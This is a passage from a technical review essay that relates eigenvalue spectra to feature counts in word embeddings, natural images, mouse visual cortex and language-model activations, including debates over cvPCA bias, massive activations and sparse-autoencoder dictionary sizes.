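However, many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also depend on the season. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the correct order (they left "May" out of the plot). In their model, the seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words that depend on the season, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect. A large seasonal eigenvalue is therefore evidence that many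 words share a pattern, but it does not determine how many, because it also depends on how strongly the words vary with the season.

Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to a symmetry. If the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the year, and their eigenvalues come in equal pairs. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this to other symmetries.

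For example, language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. Exact spherical symmetry would give equal eigenvalues in sets of one, three, five and so on, instead of pairs.

### Bottleneck size and weight decay

Correlations shape the learned directions more when the network has fewer dimensions for the same number of features. Prieto and colleagues found that when a network had 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but training with weight decay restored them.

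Storing n features separately requires a direction of about unit length for each, so the squared weights add up to about n. Projecting onto d shared components requires squared weights that add up to only d. A small hidden layer and a penalty on large weights therefore both favour shared components.

Frequent words got their own directions first. As the hidden layer grew, the months became nearly perpendicular while the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. In a network with 800 dimensions, using an R² threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in nonlinear superposition. Since 522 is less than 800, the network depended on nonlinear superposition to store more words than it had dimensions.

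Both mechanisms can help the network reconstruct the same word. The network reconstructed "Beatles" with an R² above 0.5 in normal text but close to zero when it was the only active word. In 81% of the validation samples containing the word, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative offset suppressed the false signal.

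However, a word can have a meaningful direction even when the network stores it inaccurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed clusters by meaning, because the network had placed them along components they shared with related words. Counting every word with a meaningful direction would therefore overstate how many words the layer represents.

### Does this geometry lie outside the superposition hypothesis?

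Some researchers see ordered circles as a problem for the superposition hypothesis. If features overlap only because space is limited, it should not matter which features overlap, as long as the total interference is small. On this view, the order of the months needs a separate explanation.

The experiments of Prieto and colleagues count against the stronger form of this objection. Their features are separate words, each with one direction, and compressing them is enough to produce the circle. Superposition does not by definition require overlaps to be random or harmful. The idea that a network should keep all overlaps as small as possible is an additional assumption, taken from toy models with uncorrelated features, and that assumption fails.

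The objection is still partly right, because superposition alone does not predict a circle. In the linear autoencoder, S determines every overlap wᵢ·wⱼ whenever its d-th and (d + 1)-th largest eigenvalues differ. Correlations in the data then mostly explain the circle. Prieto and colleagues also acknowledge that they lack a complete theory of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter out interference.

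Some circles do not involve superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add integers modulo 113 on data in which no integers were correlated. The network still arranged the integers in circles, because it represented sines and cosines useful for the calculation. Keeping only the directions for these values preserved 94% accuracy, and removing them reduced accuracy to 3%. The points on these circles are different values of a few features, whereas each month in the word experiment is a separate feature.

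Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by checking whether the features' arrangement matches how often they occur together. The spectrum cannot distinguish the cases, because 12 cyclically correlated features compressed into two dimensions and two uncorrelated features of equal variance both produce two equal eigenvalues.

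## Natural images and the neurons of visual cortex

Photographs of natural scenes have a power-law spectrum, and so do the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex to such photographs. Researchers have also fitted sparse features to the photographs, so we can compare the results with those of principal component analysis.

### Why the principal components of images resemble sine waves

The power spectrum of an image describes how its variance divides among sine-wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is the number of light and dark cycles per unit of distance. Field (1987) argued that natural images share consistent statistical properties. One is that power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency.

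The usual explanation is that natural scenes contain objects of many sizes at many distances, so enlarging a photograph changes its statistics very little. Let P(f) be the power at frequency f. Enlarging the image by a factor a changes P(f) to a²P(af). If this equals P(f) for every a, P(f) must be proportional to 1/f². Real scenes fit this only approximately, and the exponent varies from scene to scene.

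The sine waves come from a second regularity. Over a large collection of photographs, the covariance between two pixels depends mainly on the displacement between them, not on where in the image they are. Call this covariance c(x − y) for pixels at x and y. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave of frequency k gives

Σ_y c(x − y) e^(ik·y) = P(k) e^(ik·x)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector and its eigenvalue is the power at that frequency. This is exact if the image wraps around at its edges and approximate for small patches. The months of the year form a circle for the same reason, with time in place of position.

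In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency below f grows as f², so the wave at frequency f has a rank m proportional to f². Its eigenvalue is proportional to 1/f², and therefore to 1/m. Natural images thus have a principal component spectrum with an exponent of about 1. An exact 1/m spectrum over the 262,144 components of a 512 by 512 pixel image has a participation ratio of only about 104.

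### Sparse codes for the same images

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, respond to an edge or bar at one place and one orientation. Neuroscientists call the most regular of these neurons simple cells. The principal components of images do not look like the patterns these cells respond to. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) illustrated this with the principal components of 8 by 8 pixel patches. The components spread across the whole patch instead of concentrating in one part. Olshausen and Field also argued that describing many important forms of structure in natural images requires statistics beyond pairwise correlations.

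Their alternative was sparse coding, which they introduced in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. It uses the additive model x = Wf, where x is now an image patch and the columns of W are a dictionary of patterns. The method looks for the W and f that minimise

‖x − Wf‖² + β Σᵢ S(fᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, such as S(f) = |f| or S(f) = log(1 + f²), that favours a few large values over many small ones. Training alternates between finding the best f for each patch and adjusting W to reduce the average loss over many patches. It must also control the lengths of the columns of W, because otherwise they could grow while the values in f shrank, which would reduce the penalty.

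Olshausen and Field learned 192 patterns from image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Most of the patterns were localised, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies, much like the patterns that drive simple cells. Before training, they filtered the images to make the power spectrum roughly flat at all but the highest frequencies. The method therefore found edges even though the filter had removed most of the differences in variance that PCA uses.

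*What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) distinguishes sparse codes from compact ones. A compact code describes images with as few units as possible, and PCA produces one by keeping only the leading components. Nearly every image uses nearly every unit in such a code. A sparse code may have as many units as the input has dimensions, or more, but each image activates only a few of them, and different images activate different ones.

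Field measured sparseness by kurtosis. For values with a mean of zero, this is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, minus 3. Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian variable. For a feature that equals +a or −a on a fraction p of inputs and is otherwise zero, it is 1/p − 3, or 97 when p is 1%. In 55 natural scenes, the kurtosis of filter responses was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in visual cortex.

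A sparse code can also have more patterns than the patches have dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. In 2013, Olshausen extended the method to dictionaries with up to about ten times as many patterns as dimensions, and found new types of pattern alongside the familiar oriented ones.

Fitting a larger dictionary does not change the patches, so their covariance stays the same. A set of 8-by-8 patches has the same 64 eigenvalues whether the dictionary has 64, 128 or 640 patterns. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so a successful fit with 640 patterns does not establish that the images contain exactly 640 features.

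### Removing the edges without changing the spectrum

Randomising the phases of an image removes its sparse structure but preserves its spectrum. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of sine waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which determines where the wave's light and dark bands fall. To make a phase-randomised image, a researcher keeps every amplitude, replaces the phases with random ones and transforms back. The result looks like clouds or smoke, with no recognisable objects.

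The power spectrum depends only on the amplitudes, so it doesn't change. The covariance between pixels at any given displacement, averaged over positions in the image (again treating the edges as joined), doesn't change either. Patches cut from the two images therefore have the same principal components and eigenvalues.

The edges disappear because an edge requires waves of many frequencies to line up at one place. With random phases, the response of a localised filter is a sum of many unrelated waves, so it is close to Gaussian and has a kurtosis near zero. Field therefore proposed that the structure allowing sparse coding is in the phase spectrum. Pooling phase-randomised images with different contrasts can still produce kurtosis above zero, so the cleanest comparison is within a single image.

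Whitening, the opposite manipulation, makes all the amplitudes equal and leaves the phases unchanged, so the spectrum becomes flat but the edges remain. Graham and Field (2009), in *Natural Images*, contrast natural scenes with white noise, which has a flat spectrum and no edges. The table shows the four kinds of image, and those in the same row have the same spectrum.

| Power spectrum | Natural phases | Random phases |
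|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/f² | Natural image | Phase-randomised image |
| Flat | Whitened image | White noise |

In each row, only the left image has the edges that sparse coding finds. Someone who had only the eigenvalues could tell which row an image came from, but not which column.

### Measuring the spectrum of 10,000 neurons

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in V1 of awake mice. They used two-photon calcium imaging, which detects activity through changes in fluorescence. The main data set has seven recordings, in which the mice saw about 2,800 natural images twice each.

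The second presentation is necessary because neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same image. Some of this variation is shared between neurons, for instance when the animal starts to run. Ordinary PCA would therefore give the eigenvalues of the sum of the noise covariance and the signal covariance, which is the covariance of the average responses to each image. Averaging two presentations would only halve the noise covariance.

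Stringer and colleagues used cross-validated PCA (cvPCA) to estimate the signal variance. The method first finds the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the responses to the first presentation. It then projects the responses from both presentations onto each component, which gives two scores per image, and averages the product of the two scores over images. If the noise in the two presentations is independent, its contribution averages to zero, leaving an estimate of the signal variance along uᵢ. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) derives the method step by step from the singular value decomposition.

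The estimated variances fell approximately as 1/m, where m is the rank of the component. Stringer and colleagues fitted the exponent over ranks 11 to 500. In a later calculation on the same seven recordings, the cvPCA exponents averaged 1.01.

When Stringer and colleagues showed the mice whitened images, the neural spectrum still fell roughly as 1/m, so the neurons' exponent does not simply come from natural images, which also have an exponent of about 1. They also simulated neurons with Gabor receptive fields, the standard model of simple cells, in which each neuron responds to a sine wave that fades out away from one location. The simulated spectrum fell faster than the recorded one, so standard receptive fields do not explain the exponent either.

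### The link between the exponent and smoothness

Stringer and colleagues proposed that the exponent reflects a compromise between efficiency and smoothness. They regard a flat spectrum as the most efficient use of the population because it would make the neurons' responses uncorrelated. But if the variances fall too slowly, the code cannot be smooth, and tiny changes in an image can dominate the activity.

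The argument is simplest for stimuli that vary along one dimension, such as gratings that differ only in angle. Suppose the components are sine waves in the angle. The wave with k cycles has variance λₖ, and its slope has variance proportional to k²λₖ, because waves with more cycles are steeper. If λₖ falls as k^(−α), the total variance of the slope is proportional to the sum of k^(2−α) over all k, which is finite only if α is above 3.

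With D stimulus dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency below k grows as k^D. The wave of rank m therefore has a frequency of about m^(1/D), and the sum becomes the sum of m^(2/D−α). This is finite only if

α > 1 + 2/D

Natural images vary along very many dimensions, so the limit for them is close to 1. Stringer and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It applies as the number of components goes to infinity, since a sum of finitely many terms is always finite.

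The theory also predicts steeper spectra for simpler stimuli. To test this, the experimenters projected the natural images onto eight or four fixed patterns, which limited the stimuli to that many dimensions, and also used gratings.

| Stimuli | Dimensions | Lower limit on α | Measured α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 1 | 3 | 3.43 |
| Projected images | 4 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Projected images | 8 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
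| Natural images | Very large | About 1 | About 1 |

All four measured exponents were at or above their limits. This is good evidence that the exponent depends on the dimensionality of the stimuli. It is weaker evidence that the cortex operates exactly at the limit, since three of the exponents are clearly above it.

### A reanalysis with a different estimator

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) argues that cvPCA is biased. The method computes its components from noisy responses, so with many images the components converge to the eigenvectors of the signal-plus-noise covariance. It then measures the signal variance along these directions, which may not be the principal components of the signal.

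For example, suppose two neurons have uncorrelated signals with variances of 3 and 1, and noise with variances of 1 and 3 and a covariance of 1. Each neuron has a total variance of 4, and the principal components of the noisy responses lie at 45 degrees to the two neurons' axes. The signal variance along each component is 2, so cvPCA gives signal eigenvalues of 2 and 2 instead of the true 3 and 1, however many images the experimenter uses.

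The Schur–Horn theorem implies that any misalignment makes the spectrum look flatter than it is. In the limit of many images, the cvPCA values are the diagonal entries of the signal covariance matrix in a rotated coordinate system, and the j largest of these cannot add up to more than the j largest eigenvalues.

Pospisil and Pillow measured the bias in simulations based on the seven recordings. They gave the simulated signal a known power-law spectrum and applied cvPCA. The method underestimated the exponent when the signal and noise had the same eigenvectors, and underestimated it more when their eigenvectors were independent.

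Pospisil and Pillow instead estimate the average of each power of the signal eigenvalues, without estimating any components. For the second power, they take two different images and calculate the inner product of the first image's response in presentation one with the second image's response in presentation two. They then multiply this by the inner product of the remaining two responses. Because each response appears only once and the noise is independent, the average of this product is the sum of the squared signal eigenvalues if the mean responses are zero. Longer chains of images give higher powers. They then choose the spectrum of a given form that best matches these estimates, a method that recovered the true exponent in their simulations.

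No single power law fitted the mouse data well. A broken power law fitted better in all seven recordings, with an exponent of about 0.5 for roughly the first ten components and an average of 1.20 for the rest. The first ten components accounted for about 30% of the signal variance.

Whether this makes the responses higher- or lower-dimensional depends on the measure. The participation ratio averaged 1.68 times that of a power law with an exponent of 1, because the leading components have more equal variances. But 357 components were enough to explain 75% of the variance, compared with 902 for an exponent of 1, because the variances of later components fall off faster.

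The new exponents are consistent with the smoothness theorem, because the theorem depends only on the tail and 1.2 is above the limit of 1. But they count against the claim that the code is as efficient as smoothness allows. Pospisil and Pillow add that whether a flatter spectrum is more efficient depends on the noise in the stimulus and in the neurons.

However, the tail exponent is less certain than the bend. In a spectrum of 10,000 components with the exponents above, the components beyond rank 500 hold about a fifth of the signal variance but contribute less than 0.1% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and even less of the sums of higher powers. The tail estimate therefore depends largely on the total variance and on the assumption that one exponent describes the whole tail.

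The peer-reviewed version of the reanalysis, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the broken power law. Stringer and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Other groups continue to report simple power laws:

- *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to 1 in macaque monkeys. It used cvPCA, so the same criticism applies, and the recordings had only 166 neurons.
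- *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* used a different estimator and found a power law over more than 1,000 dimensions in both mice and humans. The human data came from functional MRI, where each measurement covers about 100,000 neurons.
- *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) studied human visual cortex using dimensions that vary together across repeated presentations or across people. This avoids taking the components from a single noisy presentation, although a limited number of images still makes them imprecise.

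The existence of a long, gradual decline is therefore well supported, but its exact shape in mouse V1 remains in dispute.

### What the exponent implies about the number of features

Under the additive model, the number of features must be at least the rank of the signal covariance. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, the linear dimension of the responses was about 30 for sets of 32 images or gratings and about 1,000 for the 2,800 natural images. The neurons would then need at least about 1,000 features to represent the larger set. The dimension grew with the number of images, so testing more images might well raise this minimum.

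These features need not be 1,000 separate properties of the visual world, because a few underlying variables can produce a long power law, as they did with the gratings. A grating's angle is a single property, but neurons respond to it nonlinearly, so their activity spreads over many components. The additive model treats each component as a separate feature.

The measured spectra rule out features that are at once uncorrelated, equally strong and randomly directed. For 10,000 neurons, a power law with an exponent of 1 has a participation ratio of about 58, and the increase that Pospisil and Pillow report would bring it to about 98. From these values, the formula for random features gives estimates of about 59 and 99 features, which are too few to produce responses with about 1,000 dimensions.

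Neither version of the mouse spectrum limits the number of features, because the Schur–Horn theorem applies to both. If the features were uncorrelated and equally strong, their typical overlap would be about 0.13 for an exponent of 1 and about 0.10 for the broken power law, however many features there were.

If the features instead have random directions and their variances follow the broken power law, going from 10,000 features to infinitely many would raise the eigenvalue at rank 100 by about 2% and the one at rank 500 by at most about 14%. The disagreement between the two estimators has a much larger effect, since changing the exponent from 1.0 to 1.2 changes the ratio between the eigenvalues at ranks 11 and 500 by a factor of about 2.1.

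The exponent also changes with the stimuli, as the experiments with gratings and projected images show. It rises from about 1 to 3.43 when gratings replace photographs, even though the mouse has the same neurons. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* likewise found that the dimensionality of responses changed systematically with the complexity of the stimulus. The exponent therefore describes how a particular set of stimuli spreads the neurons' activity across dimensions, not how many features those neurons could represent.

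## Activations of large language models

Researchers can record a whole layer of a language model while it processes millions of words. This avoids most of the sampling problems of brain recordings, but the ambiguity about features remains.

Most large language models are transformers. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector called the residual stream for each token. Each layer adds to this vector the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

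### Effective rank at three sites

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* compares attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The effective rank was calculated from the singular values of 10 million activation vectors per site, after subtracting the mean. It was around 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the middle layer's attention outputs, the effective rank averaged 2,523 across five separate sets of 10 million tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so sampling error is negligible.

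They also tested how many components the model needs. They set the activations at one site to zero, which raised the prediction error, then restored the leading components step by step and measured how much of the increase disappeared. Eliminating 99% of the increase took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The baselines differ, however, because removing one attention output leaves the rest of the network working, while removing the residual stream erases everything computed up to that layer.

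The pattern is less uniform in other models. The table gives effective ranks in the middle layer as a share of the dimensions.

| Model and text | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
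| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but in two rows the residual stream has the lowest of the three. In Qwen3-8B, the effective rank of the residual stream is 77% on Chinese text and 49% on code, with the same weights. The spectrum therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network, as it does in mouse visual cortex.

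### A high effective rank is not a flat spectrum

A spectrum can be very uneven and still have an effective rank of 90%, especially when the effective rank is calculated from the activation matrix. The next table shows four artificial spectra in 4,096 dimensions.

| Spectrum | Effective rank, activation matrix | Effective rank, covariance matrix | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues equal | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
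| Half the variance on one component, the rest equal | 3,900 | 128 | 4 |
| Eigenvalues fall as 1/rank^0.7 | 3,700 | 1,960 | 470 |
| Eigenvalues fall as 1/rank | 3,100 | 430 | 48 |

The second and third spectra have effective ranks of 95% and 90% of the dimensions, similar to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, but their participation ratios are 4 and 470. If the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, the effective rank is 77% of the dimensions, while the participation ratio is about 48.

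*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* also counts the singular values that exceed 1% of the largest. All singular values exceeded this threshold for MLP outputs and the residual stream, compared with 74.7% for attention outputs. This is a weak test of flatness too, because all four spectra in the table pass it. In the 1/rank case, the smallest singular value is 1/64 of the largest, or 1.6%.

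### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

The Shanghai researchers excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, because these rare vectors can inflate the variance along a few directions. The exclusion probably has a large effect on their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Delisle and Tan found that one component held 97% of the variance in this model's middle layer, which would limit the effective rank to at most about 2,800, even if all the other components were equal. The Shanghai researchers report 3,611 for the middle layer.

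As in GPT-2, this component comes from extremely large values in a few units, known as massive activations. Earlier layers create them at a few tokens, and they draw attention towards those tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the first position in the text, and leaving out that position reduced the component's share from 97% to 3%. Doing the same in Qwen-2.5-7B barely changed the share, which remained 99.7%. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different spectra if only one left out a single token per document.

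*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model were 30 to 40, in the final layers. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, compared with hundreds in models without such activations.

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder concentration. The unit with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five held about 19%. Even this concentration limits the participation ratio, because the first eigenvalue is at least as large as the variance of any single unit. If one unit has 9% of the variance, the participation ratio is below about 123, however many dimensions the layer has.

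Some outliers, unlike massive activations, occur on most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied units in the last layer that have extreme values on most inputs, and traced them to a tendency to predict frequent words. If such a value is nearly constant, subtracting the mean removes most of it, so it has little effect on the covariance. Massive activations remain after centring because they occur at only a few tokens.

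A model can rely on many directions even when the participation ratio of its activations is low. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), the final layer of the smallest GPT-2 model had a participation ratio of 1.4. Keeping only its 32 leading components raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29.3 to 269, because the model was relying on hundreds of directions with little variance.

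Massive activations could also complicate claims that models compress information in their middle layers. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) calculated effective ranks within single prompts for 14 models, treating each token position as a variable. The effective rank fell in the middle layers and rose again later. One very long token vector could produce a similar dip even if the number of features stayed the same, and Delisle and Tan found massive activations in the middle layers.

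### Do attention outputs contain fewer features?

Much of the difference in effective rank comes from a step that need not change the number of features, so the lower effective rank of attention outputs does not necessarily mean they have fewer features.

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B there are 32, each with 128 outputs, which together form a vector z with 4,096 entries. A learned matrix A, the output projection, then produces the attention output o = Az. The variance of o along a unit direction e is

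Var(e·o) = ‖v‖² Var(v·z/‖v‖), where v = Aᵀe

The first factor comes from the projection and the second from the heads. The Shanghai researchers calculated both factors for every principal component of o. The leading eigenvalues mostly followed the variance of the head outputs, but the projection accounted for most of the decline among the weakest components. They suggest that the heads write into overlapping subspaces, which would prevent the 32 subspaces of 128 dimensions each from filling all 4,096 dimensions.

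If A is invertible, it changes the directions of the features but not their values or their number n. When z is the sum of fᵢwᵢ, o is the sum of fᵢAwᵢ. But an invertible matrix can turn any full-rank spectrum into any other, so the part of the low effective rank that A causes is not evidence of fewer features.

A real projection may shrink some directions so much that later layers cannot use them. Since 39.1% of the components recover 99% of the loss, the remaining directions seem to contribute little to predictions, and features confined to them might be lost in practice. But features in superposition can spread over many components, and the roughly 1,600 components that matter can still represent far more than 1,600 features.

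A lower rank makes the remaining space more crowded. Suppose, as a simplification, that attention outputs used 2,523 dimensions equally and left the others empty. Randomly directed features would typically overlap by 0.020, compared with 0.016 if the outputs used all 4,096 dimensions. For the same number of active features, the standard deviation of the interference would be 27% higher. Bringing it back down would require about 38% fewer features to be active at once, but this does not limit how many features the layer stores in total.

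The design of the attention heads can also affect the rank of the residual stream. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in whether they had many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The models with wider heads generally had higher effective ranks in intermediate layers and were better at finding information in long texts. The higher effective rank could mean that these models store more features, or that they spread the variance of similar features more evenly.

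### Why live dictionary entries are not a feature count

Sparse autoencoders estimate features by rebuilding each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary, so one might count features by counting the entries that get used. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* describes dictionaries with a million entries, trained on attention outputs from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. With standard training, 87% of the entries were dead, meaning they never became active over 10 million tokens.

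The number of live entries depends on the training method, so about 130,000 may not be the true number of features in attention outputs. The researchers projected the random initial directions onto the 768 leading principal components, after which training could move them anywhere. They also used SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates an entry only when it is active. Together, these changes reduced the dead entries to below 1% and raised the number of live entries to more than 990,000, although the activations and their spectrum were the same.

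The number of live entries also depends on the dictionary's size and on how many entries the autoencoder can use at once. The next table gives the number of live entries for the middle layer, calculated from the shares of dead entries.

| Dictionary size | Attention, 32 active | Attention, 128 active | Residual stream, 32 active | Residual stream, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5,100 | 13,900 | 12,000 | 16,400 |
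| 32,768 | 6,600 | 24,400 | 17,800 | 32,700 |
| 65,536 | 8,400 | 41,200 | 25,300 | 65,200 |

For the same attention outputs, the count ranges from 5,100 to 41,200.

Sites with a lower effective rank tended to have more dead entries, but the relationship is loose. The residual streams at layers 7, 15 and 23 have similar effective ranks (3,664, 3,611 and 3,634), yet 6.7%, 45.7% and 0.3% of their entries were dead, with 32,768 entries and 32 active at once. The researchers describe the causal mechanism as unresolved.

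Several live entries can also represent one direction. Delisle and Tan found that each of their dictionaries used 38 to 106 entries to rebuild the dominant component. In GPT-2, initializing one entry along this component reduced the median number of entries used from 65 to one, so the count of live entries depends partly on initialization. Across their models, only 44% to 68% of live entries had a close match in a dictionary trained from a different random start.

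A dictionary entry can become active even if its direction is random. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) includes a control with a random dictionary, adjusted so that about as many entries were active per token as in a trained autoencoder (122.6 compared with 127.8). On the calibration sample, 89% of the random entries became active at least once.

A stricter control would be to train the same autoencoder on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The Gaussian data would have the same spectrum, effective rank and participation ratio as the activations, but no sparse features. If most entries also stayed live on the Gaussian data, the number of live entries would not be evidence of sparse features. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* does not include this control, and published examples for language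 models seem rare. The random dictionary is a weaker substitute because it changes the directions but keeps the real activations.

### The spectrum of dictionary directions

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) also applied PCA to the directions learned by sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 2,304 dimensions, and compared the result with an isotropic Gaussian cloud. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, the largest eigenvalue for a dictionary of 16,384 random directions would be about 4.8 times the smallest. The eigenvalues of the learned directions instead followed a power law, which was steepest in the middle layers.

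*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports exponents between 0.54 and 0.72 for such spectra. With these exponents, the first of 1,000 eigenvalues would be about 40 to 145 times as large as the last. The learned directions are therefore far from both a tight frame and a random arrangement.

Apart from centring, this is the spectrum of the frame operator for the learned directions, so its total is just the dictionary size. The slope is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations.

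Related features have similar directions. Li and colleagues found that entries active in the same passages tend to lie near one another. For example, entries for mathematics and computer code formed a cluster. An entry's direction predicted its group much better than random directions did.

The other explanation is the training objective. Squared reconstruction error weights high-variance components most heavily, so an autoencoder reduces its error more by placing entries along them. The slope might then partly reflect the activation spectrum. An isotropic baseline cannot separate these explanations, because it has neither related features nor unequal variances. Directions learned from Gaussian data with matched covariance would be a better baseline, since they would show the effect of unequal variances alone.

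The entries also differ greatly in strength. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* found that their average squared activations fell roughly as a power law, with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27. The power law fit only moderately well, and activations fell faster among the weakest entries. If these exponents described the variances of 100,000 uncorrelated features, the variance-weighted feature count would be about 13 to 67.

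### Does a low-rank Jacobian limit the number of features?

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. The product of all the layers' Jacobians describes how a small change at the start of the network changes the final residual stream.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this product had an effective rank of 6.7. In OLMo 3 7B, its effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training caused much of the collapse. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the bottleneck limits how many independent features a single forward pass can carry from input to output.

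This conclusion is broader than the measurements. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each activation through the layers as a single-token input, so the Jacobians leave out information arriving from other tokens. They also kept only 512 singular values when multiplying the matrices for Llama and OLMo, which limits how high the untrained network's effective rank could be.

A Jacobian's effective rank can also be much lower than its actual rank. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated effective rank from squared singular values, which gives a much lower number than the version used for Llama's activations. If the kth singular value of a 4,096-dimensional Jacobian were proportional to 1/k, its effective rank would be about 5, although all 4,096 directions would pass through. The hundredth direction would have 1% of the gain of the first, and later computations could still use it if there were little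 noise.

Even when the Jacobian's exact rank is low, the number of sparse features can exceed it. The toy network with five features in a pentagon has the output ReLU(WᵀWf + b), so its Jacobian has a rank of at most 2 for every input. It can still recover any of the five features when only that feature is active, because different inputs switch on different outputs.

Seven dimensions, close to the effective rank for Llama, can hold 28 directions that form a tight frame, with every pairwise overlap equal to +1/3 or −1/3. If only one feature is active at a time, the reading along its direction is three times as large as along any other, so a decoder can tell which of the 28 features is active.

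The claim is correct in a narrower sense. If a Jacobian has exact rank r, small independent changes to more than r features on the same input cannot all be recovered from the output. An effective rank of 7 does not set even this limit at seven features, because the exact rank may be much higher.

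## Counting features with higher-order statistics and fitted dictionaries

A layer with three features and a layer with five can have identical covariance matrices, as the triangle and the pentagon do. Telling them apart requires information beyond variances and covariances. Researchers have used fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four activations, and have also fitted dictionaries of directions to the activations.

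### Kurtosis and the number of active features

The simplest fourth-order statistic is the excess kurtosis of a projection, which Field used to measure sparseness. It equals the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. For a projection y with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])². The fourth cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their fourth cumulants.

Suppose k features, with k at least 3, lie in a plane along lines spaced 180/k degrees apart. For odd k, these lines join the center of a regular k-sided polygon to its corners. The features are independent, and each equals +a with probability p/2, −a with probability p/2, and zero otherwise. Each feature has variance pa² and fourth cumulant pa⁴ − 3p²a⁴ = p(1 − 3p)a⁴.

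Projecting the activation onto a unit vector at angle θᵢ to feature i multiplies that feature's variance by cos²θᵢ and its fourth cumulant by cos⁴θᵢ. Over evenly spaced lines, cos²θ averages 1/2 and cos⁴θ averages 3/8, whatever the direction of the projection. Therefore

excess kurtosis = (3k/8) p(1 − 3p)a⁴ / (kpa²/2)² = 1.5(1 − 3p)/(kp)

*Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for features with a different distribution. In both cases the kurtosis of a projection is 3/(2k) times the kurtosis of a single feature.

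The product kp is the expected number of active features. It is 0.15 in all four rows of the table, so the rows have the same covariance matrix.

| Features k | Activation rate p | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 8.5 |
| 5 | 3% | 9.1 |
| 15 | 1% | 9.7 |
| 150 | 0.1% | 9.97 |

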